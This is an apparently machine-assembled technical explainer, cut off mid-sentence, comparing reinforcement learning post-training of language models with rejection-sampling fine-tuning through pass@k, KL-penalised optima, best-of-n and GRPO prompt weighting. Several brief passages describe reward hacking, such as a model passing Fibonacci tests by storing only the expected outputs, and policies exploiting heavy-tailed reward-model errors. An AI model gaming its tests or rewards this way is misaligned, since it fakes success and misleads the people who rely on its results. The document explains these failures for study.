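# How much of reinforcement learning post-training is filtering the model's own good samples

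## How reinforcement learning post-training works

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics and programming, and to shape dispositions such as how readily they refuse a request or flatter a user. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is much simpler. It also samples answers from the model, but it discards the bad ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. In some experiments RFT performs nearly as well as full RL algorithms, which raises the question of what the other parts of those algorithms contribute.

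### From pretraining to the RL stage

Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Drawing one token after another produces a whole response. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Nathan Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

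Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text is now prompts paired with good responses, so it learns to answer them. Some developers skip this step and apply RL directly to the base model. The term "starting model" refers to the model just before RL, with or without SFT.

### One training step on one problem

RL treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. For example, Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", whose answer is 77.

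The current policy first generates eight responses, called rollouts, which differ because sampling is random. Suppose three reach 77 and five are wrong, including one that gets 78 because it counts 1 as a prime. A short program then extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The program doesn't check the working, so a rollout that reached 77 through two errors that cancel would also get a 1.

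The update uses each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The average here is 3/8, or 0.375, so the three correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.625 and the five wrong ones each have −0.375. The optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct rollouts somewhat more probable and those in the wrong ones somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

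In practice, each training step uses many problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL algorithms using batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each. Training repeats the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times, and Lambert finds it remarkable that the model also improves on questions it has never seen.

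This loop trains the model only on the policy's own samples, with no solutions supplied from outside. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. RFT has the same limitation, because it would have no correct samples to keep. Given the eight rollouts above, RFT would discard the five failures and fine-tune on the three correct ones. On this one step, the two methods differ in what they do with the failures and in how much weight they put on each success.

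### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its output as the score. This is the usual choice when there is no answer key. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a scorer has to judge clarity, accuracy and completeness. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for too long can produce responses that score higher without being better. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's.

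Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that marks a response right or wrong, like the check for 77. For code, the verifier runs tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in 2024 in their work on Tülu 3, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way. Many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty, on the reasoning that a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. A model can still exploit a verifier, for example by writing a function that only stores the three outputs the Fibonacci tests expect.

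### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

All three standard algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which change the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward or advantage. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how much one update can change the model.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each response's reward, then raises or lowers that response's probability in proportion to the difference. The update is noisy when it is based on few responses, and the baseline reduces this noise without changing the update's expected direction.

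PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adds a value network, another copy of the model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so that tokens in the same response can receive different advantages. PPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction, often 20 per cent, PPO stops pushing it further until the next batch.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which keeps the clipping but drops the value network to save memory. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. In the example above, the correct rollouts get about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77. A single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65.

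### Pass@1 and pass@k

To tell what training changed, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand, and a single attempt per problem measures this poorly. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled response is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its samples, so its pass@1 is 0.01. The chance that 256 independent samples all fail is $0.99^{256}$, or about 0.08, so its pass@256 is about 0.92. But a training group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, all eight fail and the problem provides no training signal for GRPO.

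In practice researchers estimate the figure from a larger pool. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out, the usual method draws $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a correct one. Averaging over a benchmark gives the proportion of problems the model solves within $k$ attempts. At large $k$ this measures coverage, the set of problems within the model's reach at that budget.

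At small $k$, the average pass@$k$ can hide how a model's successes are spread across problems. One model might solve every problem in a benchmark 1% of the time, while another solves 1% of the problems every time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 0.01, but at 256 attempts the first scores about 0.92 and the second still scores 0.01.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of RL post-training tend to slide between three statements which need different evidence.

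The filtering claim is that RL performs no better than filtering. Testing it requires running both methods from the same starting model, with the same prompts and the same number of samples. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that many comparisons use the wrong baseline. The right one is SFT on samples that a verifier or reward model has already selected. If RL beats SFT on ordinary demonstrations, we learn little about the RL update, because only the RL run had a verifier to pick out rare successes.

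The reweighting claim is that RL only changes how often a model produces responses it could already produce. It compares the same model before and after training, and need not involve filtering. The claim is meaningful only with a limit on sampling and search, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens and so can, strictly speaking, "already produce" almost any proof. Li and Liu therefore use the term accessible support, which they define as the behaviours a model can practically produce within finite limits on sampling and search. Training reweights the behaviours within this support. A behaviour counts as a new skill if the trained model produces it within a stated, practical number of samples and the starting model does not.

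The triviality claim, that RL teaches nothing that matters, does not follow from the reweighting claim, though people often infer it. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 95% makes a model that was useless to anyone who cannot check its answers into a useful one. Commercial models also provide evidence against the triviality claim. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not account for the RL stage, in which models learn among other things to solve science problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. For open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity,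 open weight models improve*, estimated in November 2026 that capability at a fixed quality of base model still rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. This estimate includes everything outside pretraining, so RL can account for only part of it, but it is hard to reconcile with the triviality claim.

An invented example shows how the filtering claim can be true while the reweighting claim is false. Suppose a puzzle takes six correct moves in a row, and the starting model gets any one move right 5% of the time. It solves the puzzle about once in 64 million attempts. We then train the model on one-move puzzles. About 13 of the first 256 samples will be correct, and we fine-tune on those, repeating the process until the model gets each move right 90% of the time. If the skill carries over to longer puzzles, the model now completes all six moves in 53% of attempts. Suppose GRPO, trained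 on the same one-move puzzles, also reaches 90% per move. RL has then done no better than filtering, but both methods have produced complete solutions that the starting model would never have produced in practice.

Training only reweighted the single moves, but it did more than reweight the solutions, so anyone who claims that RL only reweights has to say which behaviour they mean. RL can also be plainly better than filtering when both only reweight, for example if RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% and filtering stalls at 50%.

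### Elicitation or discovery

The best-known version of the reweighting claim is Lambert's elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that post-training consists of "extracting potential by amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from improving the aerodynamics and other systems during the season than from changing the chassis between years. The supporting example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version averaged 48 on popular benchmarks, up from 35 for the first, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

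The argument that RL draws out existing ability rests on how few prompts it needs. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the early 2025 Interconnects post in which Lambert set out the theory, compares supervised training on up to 14.3 million maths examples with RL on a few thousand prompts, which reached far higher scores. So little data could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch, which suggests that it already had the ability. But the prompt count makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. An RL run may use each prompt hundreds of times, with new rollouts and rewards each time, so the model gets much more feedback than "a few thousand" suggests.

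Lambert's textbook rejects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that a small set of examples then teaches it the right format. As evidence, it cites base models that learn long chains of reasoning through RL and improve across many tests. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model, and RL's share of computing has grown since. Lambert now expects the elicitation theory to hold mainly for lighter post-training recipes, and less well for frontier models.

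The opposing view is based on RL's success in games. RL agents learned Atari games and Go by trial and error, found their own strategies, and surpassed human players. According to Yue and colleagues, many researchers expected RLVR to do the same for reasoning. This expectation is reasonable because checking an answer is often easier than writing an ideal demonstration, and a verifier rewards any method that works, including one that no human has written down.

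How far the analogy holds depends on where the attempts come from. A Go program that learns purely from self-play starts with nearly random moves, so its skill must come from training. A language model's first rollouts already reflect what it learned in pretraining, and later ones may stay close to that. Yue and colleagues concluded from pass@k tests that the RLVR models they examined had found no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and suggested that the training explored too little of the space of possible text. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a small model never solved in 128 attempts but solved completely after RL in stages. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can already do. In Qu's experiments, models that performed every component skill reliably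 could still fail to improve under RL when the training samples contained no complete solution. RL worked after a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills.

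## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and what it converges to

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is named after a statistical technique. To sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly, statisticians draw from an easier one and discard the draws that fail a test. In RFT, the easier distribution is the language model and the test is a verifier or reward model. The ideal result is the starting model's own output with the failures removed. When the reward is simply right or wrong, this is closely related to the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty.

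### The procedure

Lambert describes the method as widely used but poorly documented, with no canonical implementation. Most versions follow these steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, often the ones from the SFT stage.
2. Sample n responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every response with a verifier or reward model.
4. Keep the correct responses, or the highest-scoring ones.
5. Fine-tune on the kept responses with the same next-token loss as SFT.
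6. Optionally, go back to step 2 with the new model.

Best-of-n sampling is the same procedure without the training. It draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. RFT trains the model to produce a response that good in one attempt.

Fine-tuning on a model's own samples can change its behaviour even when the scores are useless. Lambert therefore suggests a control run that trains on randomly chosen responses. If training on the selected responses does no better than training on the random ones, the scorer isn't helping.

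### How versions differ

Developers can use a reward model to keep either the best response to each prompt or the best responses across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the best response to each prompt includes one that scored only 0.6. Keeping the best five overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, so the model gets no training on the prompt it handled worst.

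A similar imbalance arises with a verifier. Out of eight samples, a problem with a 90% success rate yields 7.2 correct responses on average, and one with a 10% success rate yields 0.8. Without a cap on kept responses per problem, the easy problem has nine times the weight in training. A cap reduces this imbalance, although it can't help when all eight samples fail, which happens 43% of the time at a 10% success rate. If the developer picks the kept responses at random, the cap leaves the mix of solutions to each problem unchanged on average. Removing duplicates changes the mix, because a solution that came up five times then counts the same as one that came up once.

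Some developers sample and train once, while others run many rounds. Each new round can continue training the latest model or restart from the original parameters. Restarting limits overfitting, but it doesn't undo the earlier selection if the latest model generated the new samples. If each round trains the model to match the latest model's best-of-4 output perfectly, then after two rounds it matches the original model's best-of-16, whichever parameters the second round started from.

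### Where the method came from

The idea predates language-model post-training. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber applied to the board game Hex in 2017, a tree search finds better moves than a neural network would choose on its own. The network learns to imitate those moves, which makes the next search stronger. RFT replaces the search with repeated sampling and a scorer.

STaR, published by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, applied this loop to reasoning. The model writes its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Each round of training restarts from the original model. When the model fails a question, STaR shows it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. This step goes beyond filtering because the model wrote those samples with a hint that it won't have when it answers new questions.

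Several variants followed in 2023. RFT, from Yuan and colleagues, trains on distinct correct solutions to maths problems. RAFT, from Dong and colleagues, ranks responses with a reward model and continues training from the latest model each round. ReST, from Google DeepMind, samples a large batch and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, which reduces the sampling needed.

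Meta used RFT alone for most versions of its Llama 2 chat model and added PPO only at the end. It sampled from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the responses it kept, so they learned from a stronger model's samples rather than their own. At first Meta kept only samples from the latest round, but after one version became worse at writing rhyming verse, it brought back the best samples from earlier rounds.

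### The distribution that filtering aims at

Consider a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and let $v(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The success rate $p$ is the total probability of all accepted responses. Among the samples that pass the filter, response $y$ appears with probability

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,v(y)}{p}.$$

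This is the starting distribution conditioned on being correct. The probability of every wrong response drops to zero, and every correct response becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before. A correct solution that was three times as likely as another correct solution is still three times as likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any always-correct distribution $q$:

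$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{filter}}) + \ln(1/p).$$

The last term is fixed, and the middle term is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{filter}}$. So perfect accuracy on this prompt requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

Fine-tuning on the kept samples moves the model towards this distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filter}}\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, the minimum is at exactly $\pi_{\text{filter}}$. In practice, the pool of samples is finite and the model can overfit to it.

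Further rounds of filtering and fine-tuning help because real training is imperfect. If the first round worked perfectly, every new sample would pass the filter and a second round would change nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and refitting converges to a distribution that is always correct. Among the always-correct distributions the model can represent, it is the one closest to the starting model. Their proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models, and they note that neural networks generally fall outside it.

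Small samples are another reason to expect some drift. A solution method that the model uses 5% of the time is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight samples. Its share of the correct samples stays the same on average, but over many rounds with few samples each, it can disappear by chance, after which filtering cannot bring it back.

### The optimum of RL with a KL penalty

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

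$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out briefly, rewrites the objective as $b \ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the maximum is where the second is zero, at $\pi = \pi_b$.

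In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They treat filtering as another way of sampling from such a posterior. Some researchers extend the idea of conditioning to the persona a model adopts.

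With a right-or-wrong reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/b}$, before rescaling. The relative odds among correct responses therefore stay the same, as they do under filtering. As $b$ approaches zero, so does the probability of a wrong response, and Kruszewski and colleagues prove that $\pi_b$ approaches $\pi_{\text{filter}}$. This is the strongest theoretical argument that RL amounts to filtering, but it applies only to the ideal end point, which a training run may not reach.

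### An example with a success rate of 0.2

Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 20% of its samples, 15% by algebra and 5% by listing cases.

Best-of-4 fails only if all four samples fail, so its success rate is $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. For the KL-penalised optimum at $b = 0.5$, each correct response gets a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the success rate is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.39}{0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8} = 0.65.$$

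Full conditioning gives a success rate of 1 and costs $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, since every correct response becomes five times as likely.

| Distribution | Algebra | Listing cases | Success rate | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| KL-penalised optimum, b = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Full conditioning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

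Throughout, algebra remains three times as likely as listing cases. Best-of-4 on this problem is exactly the KL-penalised optimum for $b = 0.57$.

The methods diverge more on harder problems. If the starting model succeeds 1% of the time, best-of-4 raises that to about 4% and the KL-penalised optimum at $b = 0.5$ raises it to about 7%, so a fixed penalty leaves a hard problem mostly unsolved. Full conditioning still gives 100%, with a KL divergence of 4.61 nats from the starting model. RFT can approach this result only if sampling finds some correct responses.

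### What best-of-n costs

Researchers often compare training methods by how much reward they gain for a given KL divergence, and for best-of-n many have used the formula

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 4$ this gives 0.64 nats, well above the 0.36 in the example. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers had claimed it was exact. It is nearly exact when every possible response is improbable and has a different score, because then the $n$ samples are almost always different and only one has the highest score.

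A right-or-wrong reward breaks that condition because many responses tie for the highest reward. Once one sample is correct, drawing more cannot raise the reward. In the example, the true KL divergence cannot exceed 1.61 nats for any n, while the formula gives 3.62 at $n = 100$ and keeps growing. A comparison that uses the formula with a verifier can therefore make best-of-n look much further from the starting model than it is.

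### How close best-of-n comes to the RL optimum

Best-of-n often matches or beats RL in reward gained per unit of KL divergence. To explain this, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compare best-of-n with KL-constrained RL, which maximises reward subject to a limit on the divergence. They show that the constrained problem has a single solution, again an exponentially tilted distribution. They also prove that any method that stays within the same limit and earns almost as much reward as that solution must produce almost the same distribution.

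Their main theorem applies this to best-of-n. It assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. If the KL limit is $\delta$ nats per token and the response has $m$ tokens, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$. As responses get longer, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the RL optimum, divided by the length, goes to zero.

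The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are far from real language models. The tokens in a real response depend on each other, and a verifier doesn't score them one by one. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token response needs $e^{100}$. Dividing the divergence by the response length also weakens the result, because the total divergence could keep growing as long as it grew more slowly than the length.

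The paper's numerical tests are a better guide to practice. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the two methods stayed within 0.01 nats of each other for every n up to 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gets similarly close by making n random, as one plus a Poisson draw. If the scores are evenly spread, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted optimum's at the same average reward.

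With a verifier, no such approximation is needed. On any one problem, best-of-n exactly matches the KL-penalised optimum for some value of $b$, because both only move probability from wrong responses to correct ones. That value depends on the model's success rate on the problem. Best-of-4 corresponds to $b = 0.57$ at a success rate of 0.2 and to $b = 0.20$ at 0.8, so no single penalty reproduces best-of-4 across a whole training set.

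### Graded rewards

When a reward model gives a range of scores, filtering and RL no longer have the same target distribution. Suppose two responses score 0.9 and 0.7. A filter that keeps everything above 0.6 leaves their relative odds unchanged. The KL-penalised optimum at $b = 0.1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Best-of-n also favours the better one, but depends only on the ranking. Multiplying every score by ten therefore has no effect on best-of-n, while in RL it has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

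Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, examine a graded reward equal to the log-probability that the starting model gives a response. The KL-penalised optimum then raises each starting probability to the power $1 + 1/b$ and rescales. At $b = 1$ this squares the probabilities, so odds of 3 to 1 between two responses become 9 to 1. With this reward, RL makes common responses more common without any outside information about which are right.

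Graded scores are usually imperfect, so selecting more strongly on them can lower the quality of the output. As the number of sampled responses, n, grows, the highest score becomes more likely to be an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues show that as n grows, the true quality of best-of-n output either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. Developers worry about the case where true quality rises and then falls while the measured score keeps rising.

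### Rewards with rare, huge errors

Suppose ordinary responses score between 0 and 1, but the reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 to one piece of nonsense that the starting model produces once in a hundred million samples. If RL raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average reward goes up by 10, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01 nats. The other 999 in every thousand responses are no better than before. Best-of-4 is barely affected by the error, since it would pick the nonsense only about four times in a hundred million.

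Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no more useful than it. They also show that filtering can fail when these errors are independent of true quality. As the score threshold for keeping a response rises, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the starting level, because a huge error becomes the most likely way to pass.

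The problem was not apparent in the reward models tested. Scores from two open models looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found little to exploit. Producing the best example in 1% of responses would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't give a score that is off by a huge amount, but it can still accept wrong responses. If a tenth of the accepted responses in the 0.2 example are wrong, full conditioning raises their share of all output from 2% to 10%. Filtering and the KL-penalised optimum both upweight these responses as much as correct ones.

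### RL without a KL penalty

Many RLVR recipes set $b$ to zero. The objective then doesn't tie the policy to the starting model, and every policy that is always correct is equally good. In the example, a model that uses algebra 75% of the time scores the same as one that always uses algebra or one that always lists cases. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution, but at exactly zero that distribution is only one of many optima. Korbak and colleagues warn that the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward outputs, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want.

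Which optimum the model reaches depends on the training process. The convergence proof by Shenfeld and colleagues applies here too and suggests that policy gradients lead to the optimum closest to the starting model. But the proof treats training as a series of almost complete refits, while a real run takes small, noisy steps.

An experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues suggests the difference matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the starting model with one attempt per problem, but the starting model did better when each had 16 attempts. On one problem they examined closely, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical. A strong KL penalty preserved more of the starting model's coverage.

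They attribute the loss to the direction in which RL measures divergence. RFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filter}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises a model for missing any correct response. RL with a penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$, which penalises a model for producing responses that are unlikely under the target but penalises omissions less. Both divergences would be zero if the model matched its target perfectly. When the match is imperfect, RFT tends to spread probability too widely, while RL tends to concentrate it.

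To test this, they kept the filtered distribution as the target and varied only the divergence measure. Settings close to RL's produced a model much like the one trained with GRPO, while settings closer to RFT's gave the highest pass@256 of any method they tried but a smaller gain in pass@1. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task, but it shows that two methods with the same ideal target can produce noticeably different models.

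## How policy gradients relate to filtering

For each sampled response, both RFT and policy-gradient methods compute the parameter change that would make the response more probable, then multiply it by a number. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, expresses SFT, RFT, PPO and GRPO as one formula in which only the source of the responses and the multiplier vary. The multiplier in RFT is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, while in GRPO it is the advantage, which is negative for a wrong response.

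### The gradient on correct samples

For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the current policy gives response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be its reward, either 1 or 0. The success rate $p$ is the sum of $\pi(y)\,r(y)$ over all responses. Its gradient, $\nabla p$, is the direction in parameter space that raises $p$ fastest. Since $\nabla\pi(y) = \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$,

$$\nabla p = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

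REINFORCE without a baseline estimates the right-hand side by averaging over fresh rollouts. A wrong response has zero reward and contributes nothing, while a correct response contributes $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, as it would in SFT. One step of REINFORCE is therefore one step of SFT on the correct samples with a different step size, because REINFORCE divides by the number of rollouts and SFT divides by the number kept.

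The match is exact only while the samples are fresh. If RFT samples once from the starting model $\pi_0$ and then takes many steps, it maximises something slightly different. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. It rewrites the success rate as an average over the old samples and applies the inequality $u \ge 1 + \ln u$, which gives

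$$p \;\ge\; p_0 + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[r(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the starting success rate. Fine-tuning on the filtered samples maximises the right-hand side, so it pushes up a guaranteed minimum for the success rate. At the start of training the two sides are equal and have the same gradient. They separate as the model moves. In the earlier example with a starting success rate of 0.2, a model that has reached the filtered distribution is always correct, but the bound only guarantees $0.2 \times (1 + \ln 5) = 0.52$.

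### What a baseline changes

Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's own responses is zero. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, provided $b$ doesn't depend on the response being scored. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes that response's reward, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only shrinks the expected update by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight.

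It follows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and unlimited fresh samples, lowering the probability of failed samples pushes the model in the same direction as raising the probability of successful ones, a rule stated in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a policy has three possible responses: A is correct and has probability 0.2, while B and C are wrong and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The parameters are the three raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Training only on successes, with a multiplier of 1, changes the scores on average by +0.16 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.06 for C. Training only on failures, with a multiplier of −1, produces the same average changes.

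Training on successes and training on failures differ in real batches, which are finite. If the only sample is the wrong answer B, training on successes does nothing. Training on failures changes the scores by +0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.3 for C, so C, which is also wrong, gains more than the correct answer A. This error disappears only when the updates are averaged over many samples.

Baselines help because they reduce such noise. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and all eight rollouts are correct. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability of the sampled solutions at the expense of correct solutions that weren't sampled, so a rare method can disappear by chance. A baseline of 0.9 cuts each rollout's multiplier from 1 to 0.1. According to Decugis and colleagues, the baseline that minimizes noise is the average reward weighted by how strongly each response moves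 the model. This equals the plain average only if successes and failures move the model about equally, which may not hold in language models because failures are often longer.

### How each method weights prompts

A method also has to weight the many prompts it trains on. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function $h(p)$ over the prompts. The update for one prompt is then $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, so the slope $h'(p)$ is the weight the method gives to an improvement on that prompt.

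REINFORCE has $h(p) = p$, so every prompt has a weight of 1. RFT has the same weights if it pools all the correct responses and treats them equally. If it averages over the correct responses within each prompt, the expected update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y \text{ correct}\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p,$$

and the weight is $1/p$. A cap of one randomly chosen correct response per prompt has the same effect on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Its weight is therefore $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

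These formulas assume unlimited samples. The table also gives the weights for groups of eight, calculated from formulas in Bay and Yearick and in Tajwar and colleagues (2026), *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering averaged within each prompt, unlimited samples | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Filtering averaged within each prompt, eight samples | 7.7 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
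| GRPO, unlimited samples | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 2.6 | 1.86 | 2.6 |

With eight samples per prompt, the large weights on hard prompts mostly disappear, because at a 1% success rate most groups contain no correct response to reinforce.

The gradient $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones, so it is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A weight of 100 therefore also doesn't mean that hard prompts dominate training. At $p = 0.01$, the weight times $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 for REINFORCE, 0.1 for GRPO and 0.99 for the logarithm. REINFORCE barely trains on such a prompt, while the logarithm multiplies the difference in gradients by about twice as much as it does at $p = 0.5$.

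Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with success rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, but GRPO still brought the hardest quarter of problems to an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. The simulation gave each problem its own single parameter, so it left out how learning one problem can help or hurt another in a language model.

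### Maximum-likelihood RL

Tajwar and colleagues argue that $\log p$ is the better objective, because supervised learning already maximises the log-probability of the right answer. They connect it to pass@k through the expansion

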